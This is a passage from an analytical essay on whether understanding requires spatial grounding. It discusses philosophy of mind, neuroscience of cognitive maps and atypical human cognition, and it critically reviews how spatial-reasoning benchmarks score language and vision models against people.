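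To test the general claim, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. He holds that anything we can coherently conceive is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in several theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment, and finds each plausible for some thoughts but not for all.

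The weak point is the step from conceivable to possible. People could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, and thinking might similarly turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers accepts that his arguments are far from conclusive, but replies that a Martian or a machine that met every ordinary condition for thinking would be doing something just as good, whatever we called it. He concludes only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thinking in language models, and doesn't argue that they actually think.

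Chalmers sees space as one of the limits on what a pure thinker could understand. A pure thinker could have a mathematical conception of space, with dimensions and distances, but he is inclined to think that part of our ordinary concept comes from perceiving space, and that a pure thinker would lack that part. On this account, a mind without spatial experience would understand some things fully and space only partly, which is a much smaller loss than the first premise requires.

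### Maps in the brain

Brain research seems to support Li's claim about abstract thought most directly. Rats have place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells, which each fire at many spots that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2016 Constantinescu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in people thinking about something other than places.

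*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues in which volunteers learned a "bird space" with two dimensions, leg length and neck length. The ratio between the changes in the two lengths set a direction of travel, and certain birds along the way were paired with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, the volunteers watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and then chose the symbol that the bird would have reached. The researchers found a signal with the six-fold symmetry of a hexagonal grid, in much the same brain regions as during physical navigation. The signal was still there in sessions more than a week later.

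In *Navigating cognition*, Bellmund, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2018) built a general theory on such results, in which the brain's navigation system supplies a geometric code for knowledge. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *Navigating our thoughts*, made a bolder claim: "Humans think using their brain's navigation system".

That goes beyond the evidence, since a signal can accompany thinking without producing it. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave people a task in which several target locations suddenly rotated by the same angle. People quickly adjusted by using the targets' relative positions. The grid-like signal also rotated, but it lagged behind their behaviour, so it is unlikely to have caused the quick adjustment. However, *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports that the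 signal changes with people's distance from a goal in a space of concepts, which is easier to explain if the brain is using it. The signal also doesn't appear in every study. The vowel study looked for it as people moved through a space of vowel sounds, and reports activity that wasn't hexagonal.

Another explanation is that spatial representation depends on general concept learning, rather than the reverse. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* (Mok and Love, 2019) applies a simple model of how people learn categories to a spatial task. The model keeps a fixed number of points, called clusters, in a space of features, and each new item moves the nearest cluster slightly towards it. When the items are animals, the clusters gather around the combinations of features that animals have, leaving gaps where there are none, since no animal is both as heavy as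 an elephant and able to fly. When the items are the positions of a simulated rat wandering around an empty box, every position comes up about equally often, so the clusters spread out into a hexagonal pattern, much like tennis balls tipped into a box.

In a square box, 45.3% of the simulations met the usual criterion for a grid pattern, compared with 45% in recordings from real brains. The patterns also weakened in a trapezoidal box, as they do in rats. The bird experiment covered every combination of leg and neck length, so the same learning rule would produce a grid there too. Mok and Love conclude that spatial maps may be a special case of a general way of learning concepts. Their simulation can't show that the brain works like this, but it shows that the bird result can be explained without assuming that thought depends on navigation.

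The word "space" is also ambiguous. It can mean physical space, or it can mean a set of features with distances and directions between them, like the "bird space", where one feature is leg length. A mind could have the second kind without ever having been in a room. Peter Gärdenfors, a co-author of the 2018 theory, has long argued that people think in such geometric spaces. Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Geometry of Thought* (2019) recounts a 2014 talk in which he suggested that this lets people do things computers can't, such as generalise easily from a few cases. But language models also represent words as vectors, with distances and directions between them. If thought needs geometry only in this sense, language models don't obviously lack it.

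### People who lack sight, imagery or spatial skill

Studying people with unusual combinations of abilities can show which abilities depend on others. Even people blind from birth develop an accurate sense of space, according to research summarised in *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026). Blind people have plenty of spatial experience, so this finding is not evidence against the idea that understanding needs space. If anything, it supports Li's view, since it suggests that people learn about space through whatever senses they have.

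People with congenital aphantasia have never been able to form mental images. Magnan and Kozlowski report that people with the condition have normal accuracy on mental rotation and spatial layout tasks, and they cite a 2021 drawing study by Bainbridge and colleagues in which aphantasic participants had worse memory for objects but not for their locations. This counts against the idea that spatial reasoning requires mental images, and so against the idea that a model must generate images to reason about a scene. However, people who see no mental image may still keep track of positions in another form. The diagnosis also rests largely on people's descriptions of their own experience, which are hard to check.

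Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, comes closer to being a counterexample to the first premise. Many people with it talk fluently and have large vocabularies for their overall level of ability, yet they find it very hard to copy a pattern with blocks or draw a recognisable object. Language can therefore develop well beyond the ability to build or draw shapes. But their spatial ability is uneven rather than absent, and they usually recognise faces and objects well. They also have some difficulty with language, particularly spatial prepositions, which fits the idea that grounding works word by word. Most also have an intellectual disability, so the syndrome can't show that general intelligence survives a severe spatial weakness.

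All of these people have some spatial experience, and testing the strong claim would require someone with none. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense, including the bodily senses, since birth. He thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think, though even that would only be a fact about how human brains develop.

### Grounding without a body

One reply is that intelligence needs grounding, but grounding doesn't need a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that a system would meet all of them if it had motivation, could make predictions, understood causes and learned from experience. They say prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well without it. They argue that the other three do, because an agent has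 to tell good outcomes from bad ones and find out what its actions change, which requires its symbols to be connected to something outside themselves.

A digital environment can supply this. Their example is a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep files, write its own tools and ask a human helper to carry out simple instructions. Its goal is to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, see which earns more, and shift its effort to that. Words such as "file", "error" and "payment" are then tied to consequences the agent can check.

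The argument against needing a body is better than the argument for needing grounding. If the four abilities are enough for intelligence and an agent without a body can have all of them, then a body isn't necessary. To show that grounding is necessary, Ma and Narayanan would also have to show that every intelligent agent must have at least one of the abilities that depend on it. They show that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but prediction together with some ability not on their list might.

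They also concede that physical experience may be the only practical way to acquire an intuition for how objects behave, even though a system could in theory learn it from images and sound. They don't think this matters, because they take intelligence to be mastery of one's own environment, and an agent that operates on the internet doesn't need to catch a ball. Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of things an adult can do would still count the lack of this intuition as a shortcoming.

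*From Perception to Action* calls the ability to match images with text "symbolic grounding" and uses "spatial grounding" for understanding distances, physics and the results of actions. It also calls spatial intelligence "orthogonal", meaning that it varies independently of skill with symbols. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all other understanding is built on space. If the two are independent, a system could lack spatial grounding and still understand most of what it talks about.

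### How much about space a model can learn from text

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that text-only models had learned a good deal about space, although Harnad's dictionary example suggests that a learner with only text could never get started. They fed place names to Llama 2 models and trained simple probes, small models that read a property from another model's internal activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes worked well on places that weren't in their training data. Chalmers describes related work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which a model trained on text about spatial directions arranged those directions in nearly the same way as a model also trained on images.

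This is possible because the patterns of words in text carry traces of geography. For example, people write more often about trains between nearby cities than between distant ones. But text leaves out some spatial information. Imagine a mirror image of our world, in which people use "left" for the side that we would call right. Their libraries would match ours word for word, so a model that had read only text could know every relation between left and right and still be unable to tell which was which. One labelled photograph would be enough to show it, though no question put in words would ever reveal the gap in its knowledge. Text alone can therefore provide something like the structural conception of space that Chalmers allows his pure thinker.

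Knowing where cities lie is also easier than reasoning about a scene. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SiT-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning entirely in words. Its 3,892 questions are about detailed written descriptions of photographs, floor plans, game scenes and robot footage, with distances and angles where needed. People scored 74.4%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, but it was also trained on images. The best model trained only on text, the small open model Qwen3-8B, scored 45.0% when it reasoned before answering.

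| SiT-Bench task | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (text only) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.4% | 59.5% | 45.0% | 27.3% |
| Working out how the viewer or an object moved | 83.0% | 92.8% | 78.2% | 50% |
| Counting objects across overlapping views | 73.4% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 25% |
| Mental rotation from coordinates | 68.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 25% |

The text-only model came close to human performance at tracking movement but did no better than chance at rotation or at combining several views. Poor visual perception can't explain these failures, since the tasks required no vision. But the models tested date from late 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The scores therefore show what small models had learned from text by then, and don't establish a limit on what models can learn from it.

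SiT-Bench also gives a rough measure of how much learning from images adds. Guo and colleagues compared text models with related models that had also been trained on images, and concluded that seeing millions of pictures had improved the latter's grasp of spatial language. In two sizes of Qwen3, the image-trained models led by about four points when the models answered immediately. When they reasoned first, the lead shrank to 0.6 points in the larger size and 1.4 in the smaller, so reasoning in words made up for most of what the pictures had added. This counts somewhat against the view that words about space are meaningless to a system that has never seen any, although the evidence comes from only a few models in one family.

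### Adding geometry without pictures

Magnan and Kozlowski, writing in November 2026, agree with Li that language models have no real grasp of space but disagree about how to fix this. They take their title from Schopenhauer, who distinguished reasoning in concepts from a direct intuition of how things fit together in space and time. They argue that language models have only conceptual reasoning, partly because people rarely write down the elementary geometry that every reader already knows. For example, an author might write that a beam cleared a doorway without giving the angles. They also argue that a model should be able to reason about space without pictures, since blind people and people with aphantasia do.

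They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-only model, a workspace for flat shapes. Each object in it has a position, an angle and a size, stored as

$$\vec{p} = (x,\ y,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ s)$$

together with 32 numbers that describe its outline. (Storing the sine and cosine avoids a jump between 359° and 0°.) The objects enter the model as tokens alongside the words. When the model reads "move the coin right", it updates the coin's numbers directly and doesn't write out a new description. Before it answers a question, a mask hides all the earlier text, so that it has to read the answer from the objects. The additions increased the number of weights by 4.4%.

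The model answered 71% of 300 new problems correctly. Accuracy fell to 38% when Magnan and Kozlowski replaced the objects with zeros just before the answer, and to 36% when they replaced them with random objects. The descriptions in another 200 problems contained no coordinates, only phrases such as "left of". The model built a layout that satisfied every stated relation in all the problems with familiar nouns and in 99% of those with nouns that weren't in its spatial training. It could often produce a suitable outline for those nouns as well, which suggests that it had already learned from text roughly what a croissant or an umbrella looks like.

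The drop to 38% shows that the answers came from the workspace, but not that the model needed one, because the mask had blocked every other source. Testing that would require giving the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B the same problems, with the text visible and time to reason, and Magnan and Kozlowski don't report doing so. Many of the problems involve adding and subtracting coordinates, which a language model can do in words.

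The model also did worst on the questions that depended most on geometry. It answered 98% of questions about relative position correctly, but only 55% of those about whether outlines touched or how much space was between them. Giving it the exact positions and shapes raised that figure only to 58%, so most of the errors came from interpreting the geometry rather than storing it.

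## How spatial ability is tested, and where people still lead

The argument's second premise is only about scores on spatial tests, not about what understanding requires. Even so, it is harder to check than it looks, because the makers of a test decide how to score answers and which mistakes to look for.

### From a video to a score

In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, labs and factories. Other researchers had already scanned these places in 3D, so a program could look up where everything was and fill in most of the questions from templates. Four of the eight tasks are about layout. They ask how many chairs are in a room, for instance, or whether the sofa would be on the left of someone standing at the stove and facing the television. Three tasks ask for a measurement: the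 length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the floor area of a room. The last asks in what order objects first appear. (A model can get some of these right without watching the video, which is a separate problem.)

A multiple-choice answer is simply right or wrong. Numerical answers need partial credit, since almost nobody could say exactly how long a sofa is. For these, VSI-Bench uses mean relative accuracy. If $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the answer,

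$$MRA = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, the score is the share of ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that are larger than the answer's relative error. Suppose a table is 2.0 m long and the model answers 2.25 m. The relative error is 0.25/2.0, or 0.125. That is below the eight tolerances from 0.50 to 0.15 but not below 0.10 or 0.05, so the answer scores 0.8.

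To get full marks for this table, an answer must be within 10 cm of its true length, 2 m. The rule also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An answer that is too low by a factor of 1.6 (1.25 m) scores 0.3, but one that is too high by the same factor (3.2 m) scores zero.

People answered 400 of the questions, 50 from each task, with no time limit and unlimited replays. They averaged 79%, 33 points ahead of the best model of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored between 94% and 100% on the layout and order tasks. Their overall average implies that they scored only about 50% on the three measurement tasks, where the model was not far behind. The 33-point gap therefore combines large gaps in working out a layout with small ones in estimating sizes and distances.

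Models have improved since then. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 55% for GPT-5. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports 68.8% for SenseNova-SI, whose developers added a great deal of spatial training data. That is about ten points below the human score, but a model could now close the rest of the gap by measuring better than people do, without matching them on layout.

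### Which picture doesn't fit

The four-picture task that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 gives no partial credit, and the solver must find the answer without knowing what kind of change to look for. They took virtual rooms from seven sources and made one of six kinds of edit: swapping two objects, moving one, turning one by 30 to 90 degrees, deleting one, changing an object's appearance or replacing it, or reflecting the whole room.

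The test has 1,000 questions, selected from more than 10,000 candidates. In each question, the edited picture and at least two of the others had to show the evidence clearly. Before a question could enter the test, a reviewer who had never seen it tried to solve it from the pictures alone. Reviewers also rejected questions that a solver could answer by listing the objects in each picture or by noticing that one picture looked strange on its own.

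| Edit | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 101 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Object altered or replaced | 101 | 97.0% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Room reflected | 101 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Object deleted | 101 | 98.0% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Object moved | 250 | 71.6% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Object turned | 346 | 76.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
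| All | 1,000 | 83.3% | 39.7% | 34.9% |

The size of the gap depends on the kind of edit. Astra Pro detects that two objects have changed places almost as well as people do, but it almost never detects that one has turned. Moved and turned objects, which people also find hardest, make up 60% of the questions. If each kind of edit counted equally, people would score 89% and Astra Pro 56%, so the gap would shrink from 44 points to 33. Neither weighting is more correct, because the kinds of edit have no natural proportions.

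The last column comes from a check on the models' explanations. Ten copies of Claude Opus 5 screened the explanation behind each correct choice, and a human reviewer made every final decision. An explanation passed if it identified a real change that justified the choice. The check made a large difference on turned objects, where Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the six models, 9.5%, but gave a valid explanation for only 1.2% of the questions. People only had to pick a picture, so some of their correct answers may have been lucky. Their score of 83.3% is therefore fairly compared with the model accuracy of 39.7%, rather than the 34.9% that remained after the explanation check.

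### Why models can do worse than guessing

On turned objects all six models scored between 5% and 10%, far below the 25% that guessing would earn.

The suspicious-looking pictures that mislead the models are included on purpose. One of the three unchanged pictures is often a distractor, whose camera view can leave an object out of frame, hide it behind furniture, or show things that appear in no other picture. Suppose a model can't tell that a chair has turned and picks the distractor 70% of the time. If its other choices fall evenly on the remaining three pictures, it picks the right one only 10% of the time. Astra Pro's score of 7% therefore suggests that it usually misses the rotation and mistakes a harmless difference for the answer.

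A cruder method fails in the same way. Cao and colleagues had 17 image encoders pick the picture whose vector was least similar to the other three. That picture was usually the wrong answer. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7% overall, and at most 9.9% on swapped objects.

Cao and colleagues designed these distractors after studying how models go wrong. They first tested five models on 100 questions. Without designed distractors, wrong answers were spread roughly evenly across the unchanged pictures. When one of those pictures was a designed distractor, its share of the errors was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of either of the others.

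This makes the test a search for a weakness. Astra Pro scored 39.7% on questions whose makers knew what confuses models, and it would probably do better with an ordinary set of photographs. Nobody searched in the same way for questions that confuse people, and a test full of questions about exact distances would have made people look worse. Still, Astra Pro wasn't one of the five models in the original trial, so the makers didn't fit the distractors to its errors. People's scores also show that the questions are solvable. The test is good evidence that the weakness exists, but weak evidence of how often it would matter in everyday use.

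### Removing the distractor and supplying the camera positions

Cao and colleagues also replaced the distractor in the trial questions with a clear frontal view of the original scene, for every kind of edit except turned objects and reflected rooms. Astra Pro then found every deleted and swapped object and nearly every altered one. Four other models reached at least 80% on each of these three kinds of edit. Astra Pro's score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%.

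The replacement both removed misleading information and added better evidence, so the experiment can't show which helped more. The models can see most of these changes when they have a direct comparison, but they have trouble telling whether a difference between two pictures comes from the room or the camera.

If that is right, telling a model where each camera stood should help. Cao and colleagues tried this and several other kinds of help on 100 questions from the final test.

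| Help given to GPT-6 Astra | All 100 questions | Moved objects (20) | Turned objects (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Astra Pro's original answers) | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Advice on how to compare the pictures | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| A list of the six kinds of edit | 44% | 30% | 17% |
| The advice and the list together | 48% | 25% | 22% |
| Instructions and tools to build a rough 3D model of the room | 47% | 15% | 17% |
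| The advice and exact camera data | 61% | 70% | 39% |

The first row is a poor baseline because Cao and colleagues chose the 100 questions partly by how Astra Pro had answered them, and it had got 76 of them wrong. It would probably have got some of these right on a second attempt without any help. Comparing advice alone with advice plus camera data avoids this problem, because both were new attempts. Adding camera data raised accuracy from 40% to 61%, and the model found 14 of the 20 moved objects instead of 4, with a valid explanation every time.

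This supports the idea that the models struggle to separate the camera's movement from an object's. People had no camera data either, and had to infer the positions from the pictures. Astra could not do this well enough even when it built its own 3D model, and found only 3 of the 20 moved objects that way. Turned objects stayed hard in every condition, so finding the viewpoint is only part of the difficulty. Each group had only 18 or 20 questions, though, so a few lucky answers can change a percentage noticeably.

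### What training on the task changed

Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small open model that went from 22% to 42% on new rooms. They trained one version on answers alone and another on answers with explanations of what had changed. The answers-only version reached 33% overall. The version trained with explanations did better mainly on turned objects, where it scored 58% compared with 33%. Each version was trained only once, and an overall difference of this size could still be due to chance.

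Even so, the small model's 58% on rotated objects is far above Astra Pro's 7% on the full set of such questions. Cao and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged during training, so if the small model did learn to recognize rotations, the encoder must already have been supplying the necessary information.

The trained model may instead have learned something about how this test builds its questions. When Cao and colleagues showed the same four pictures in four different orders, the version trained with explanations answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders. The order wouldn't affect a model that had worked out the layout of the room. They also didn't grade this model's explanations, although they had graded those of the larger models.

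### Questions that people answer at a glance

The rooms in the four-picture task are artificial. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs and videos and asks about things people infer with little effort, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The solver writes a short answer to each of the 522 questions, with no options to choose from, and Claude Opus 5 checks it against a list of points it must contain. Judges from two other companies agreed with Claude's decisions more than 95% of the time.

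People scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, scored 53.6%. With the picture or video hidden, Astra scored 6.6%, so the questions can't be answered from general knowledge alone.

Only one of the test's four parts is about physical space. The others cover time and causes, social situations, and abstract patterns.

| Part of the test | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
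|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 |
| Physical space | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 |
| Social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 |
| Abstract patterns | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 |

Astra trails people by about as much on spatial questions as on everything else, and by slightly more on questions about social situations, such as why a man stopped running for a bus. Anyone who argues that models specifically lack spatial ability has to explain the social gap too. A general difficulty with picking up clues from pictures would explain both.

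The human score also partly reflects how the test was built. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and Guo, Gu and colleagues kept only the 15% or so on which independent reviewers agreed unanimously. This is a sensible way to ensure that each question has a clear answer, but it also removes many questions that people would have got wrong, so a high human score was likely from the start. The twenty people who then took the test were professional annotators.

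Some weaknesses are specific to one model. Astra scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the test as a whole, but on questions about what someone could physically reach, Astra scored 22% at its highest effort and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. These figures are rough, because the test's eleven categories average only a few dozen questions each. Still, if another model of broadly the same kind scores almost three times as high, Astra's score can't show a limit of the whole approach.

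Researchers disagree about whether such failures come from seeing or from reasoning, partly because they define those terms differently. Guo, Gu and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing something that the scene implied, and 5% to reasoning. Yang and colleagues had earlier examined 163 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on VSI-Bench and attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning. The apparent contradiction comes from how the studies categorize errors. Misjudging the size of a gap between two cars, for example, counts as a perception error in the first study and a reasoning error in the second.

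Guo, Gu and colleagues ran four models inside coding tools that let the models crop, enlarge and re-examine the images. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, but cases where a model took objects that overlap in a picture to be lined up in depth only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about how far away things are. The best combination of model and tools scored 59.3% on the 388 questions used for this comparison.

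### The skills that are weak in test after test

A weakness that appears on only one test could be a quirk of that test. Cai and colleagues, in a project also known as EASI, looked for patterns by running the leading models of 2025 on eight spatial tests and sorting the tasks into six skills:

- metric measurement, such as estimating the size of a room;
- spatial relations between objects that are all in view;
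- mental reconstruction, which means working out an object's full shape from limited views and includes mental rotation;
- perspective taking;
- deformation and assembly, such as folding a flat net into a cube;
- comprehensive reasoning, which combines several skills with memory, as in planning a route.

The tests have different numbers of answer options, so raw percentages aren't comparable. Cai and colleagues therefore put multiple-choice scores on a common scale:

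$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On this scale, guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance scores 100%. For example, GPT-5 answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on MMSI-Bench, a test with several images per question where guessing gets 25% right. That gives it a score of 22% on this scale. People answered 97.2% correctly, which gives them 96%. Across the eight tests, GPT-5 averaged 43% and people averaged 86%.

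GPT-5 reached human level on some measurement and spatial relations tasks, but it was often more than 30 points behind humans on the other four skills. It did worse than chance on one test of three-dimensional mental rotation, and the best model was about 46 points worse at rotating solid objects than flat ones. In the four-picture task, a different and much newer model also had the most trouble with rotated objects.

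Models are weak at perspective taking in newer tests too. CityCube's questions require combining different views of a city. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that people score 87.4% on the perspective-taking questions, against 51.9% for the best model in that evaluation. On the world-knowledge questions, people lead by only five points.

The other recurring problem is combining many partial views into one map. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the objects from a video on a 10-by-10 grid. The distance on its map was right to within one square 64% of the time for objects close together, but never for objects at opposite ends of the grid. The model seemed to represent many separate parts of the room but not how they fit together.

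In *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a tour of a simulated home and then sees one picture from a spot the tour never visited. In one task, it has to say which way an object outside the picture lies. In another, it marks on a floor plan which way the camera is facing. People scored 85 on the floor-plan task, while the best model scored 21.5, barely above the 15.6 expected from random guessing.

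Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked that the models could handle a single view by repeating the direction questions with a picture that showed the object, and no video. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 22 to 61, and GPT-5's from 31 to 66. The researchers conclude that these models process individual views well but fail to combine them.

The rise is less impressive than it looks, because an object in the picture has to be somewhere in front of the camera. The score is the average share of answers within 15, 30 and 45 degrees of the truth. If a picture spans 90 degrees and objects are equally likely to be anywhere in it, a model that always answers "straight ahead" is within 15 degrees a third of the time, within 30 degrees two thirds of the time, and always within 45, which gives it a score of 67. This objection applies less to the distance questions, where the results are mixed. With the object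 in view, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 27 to 56, but GPT-5's rose only from 27 to 31, so the conclusion fits Gemini better than GPT-5.

### Where people are weak too

The human lead also varies with the type of question. On GST-Bench's questions about how far away an object is, people scored 41.5 and the best model 42.0. VSI-Bench and *FlowBench* (2026) show the same contrast between layout and measurement. On FlowBench, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations between objects, but 71.3% of questions that depended on whether an object was within a certain distance. People seem to remember well which objects are next to each other, but not how many metres apart they are.

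People also struggle with unfamiliar geometry. One task in *HumanPhys* (2026) requires them to transform a three-dimensional lattice in their heads. They spent a median of 92 seconds on each question and scored only 39.3. If a "structured" grasp of space meant being able to transform any arrangement, most people would lack it too. People do best on tests that involve rooms, streets and everyday objects, with which they have a lifetime of practice.

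### How large the gaps are now

The table shows the widest gaps between people and models on 2026 tests. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, it counts only the questions about physical space.

| Test | People | Best model tested | Chance level | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-picture task | 83.3% | 39.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 25% | Ten adults, one answer per question |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, physical space | 94.9% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | No options; 5.5% with the image hidden | Twenty professional annotators |
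| GST-Bench | 79.1 | 42.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 20.0 | Twenty questions for each of 12 tasks |
| CityCube | 88.3% | 58.1% (Qwen3.5-27B) | — | Score reported by the test's makers |

Only the top two rows show results for a leading model of autumn 2026. GST-Bench appeared in August 2026, but its strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025. The CityCube figure comes from an evaluation in which a mid-sized open model did best. Newer models might do much better on both. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* as a whole, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. On the four-picture task, their Pro versions scored 24.2% and 39.7%. A gap measured on last year's models can therefore be 15 or 20 points too large.

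The older tests in Cai and colleagues' collection have aged in this way. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks, including VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench and two others from that collection. Astra scored 89.6 on three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning, 4.5 points below the human score of 94.1. The same model family is more than 40 points behind people on the four-picture task, which also requires combining several views. The task's distractors explain some of the difference between the two gaps, and its large share of turned objects explains more.

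Rasheed and colleagues still found a clear human lead when a model had to give a precise location. In 3D visual grounding, a system reads a description of something in a room and marks the region of space it refers to. Astra scored 73.8 and people scored 95.0. Astra was also less accurate than specialized programs at estimating depth, and its error in reconstructing a scene from several views was about 2.3 times theirs. Those programs are also neural networks trained on images, so neural networks can learn to recover accurate geometry from pictures.

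## Tests on which models have caught up with people

To find out whether the spatial weakness persists, researchers have to give the same test to successive generations of models. On one demanding spatial test, the best models went from roughly chance to the human score in about a year.

### From photographs to a floor plan

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tests whether models can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. A model has to work out which photographs show the same room, how the rooms connect and how large each room is. It draws walls in black and doors in green and puts a red dot in each room, so that a program can read the plan.

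Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* (May 2026) gives this task only to agents, meaning models that can open files, run programs and revise their work. Each agent goes through 50 apartments in turn and keeps the same notepad throughout.

The program compares the agent's plan with the true one on six points. Half of the score is the overlap in room-to-room connections. The number of doors each room has counts for 20%, the overall density of connections for 10%, the number of rooms for 10%, and the number and orientation of the doors for 5% each. The overlap is a Jaccard similarity. If $A$ is the set of connections in the true plan and $B$ the set in the agent's plan,

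$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of connections the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose an apartment has, from largest to smallest, a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen, a hall and a bathroom. The hall has doors to the living room, bedroom and bathroom, and the kitchen opens off the living room. An agent's plan is correct except that the kitchen opens off the hall. Three of the five distinct connections in the two plans appear in both, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

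In the first version of the test, the program identifies rooms by their size rank, not by name. If someone draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom, the program mistakes each of these rooms for the other. Only two of the four true connections then match, and the two plans contain six different connections in total, so the overlap drops to 0.33. Even with full marks for everything else, this plan scores 0.67 overall. The plan with the misplaced kitchen door scores higher, at about 0.78, if the doors-per-room component is an ordinary correlation. The second version uses the same components and weights, so it probably has the same problem.

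Andon Labs then rescales the scores so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. In the first version, the baseline came from typical floor plans that models drew without seeing any photographs, so a plan that scores 0 is no better than a guess based on what apartments are generally like.

### The rise to the human score

In September 2025, most of the models that Petersson and colleagues tested did no better than the baseline. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did somewhat better. Letting models work as agents hardly helped. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding agent, looked at all the photographs, wrote a program to draw the plan, and submitted the result without looking at it. Claude 4 Opus checked and redrew its plans but still didn't beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

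When Blueprint-Bench 2 appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 0.362. LLM Reference's *Blueprint-Bench 2* lists a score of 0.386 for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, taken from Anthropic's launch figures. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 0.497. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586.

Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models have improved as well as its largest models, rising from 0.067 (Sonnet 4.6) to 0.249 (Sonnet 5) and then 0.393 (Sonnet 5.5). But some releases scored lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, compared with 0.245 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the scores of the record-setting models and finds a rise of 0.04 a month. At that rate, a model would draw perfect plans in late summer 2027, although progress on a test often slows as scores approach the maximum.

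### How much the tie proves

The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. The first version also used 12, and Petersson and colleagues describe giving the task to "a human", so the baseline may represent a single person. An average over so few apartments is imprecise. If that person's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across apartments, the true average could plausibly be from about 0.46 to 0.71, so Astra might also be level with people, or Gemini 4 Carbon might still be behind.

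People may also be better at the task than 0.586 suggests. In the first version, the person got all the connections right in every plan and lost points for ranking rooms wrongly by size. Petersson and colleagues suspected that a different scoring method would make the human lead much larger. They had tried using language models to read the plans, so that rooms could keep their names, but the models made too many mistakes. A fairer method would probably raise Gemini 4 Carbon's score too, by an unknown amount. Under the current method, equal totals can come from different errors, and the model may be connecting rooms wrongly where the person only misjudged their areas.

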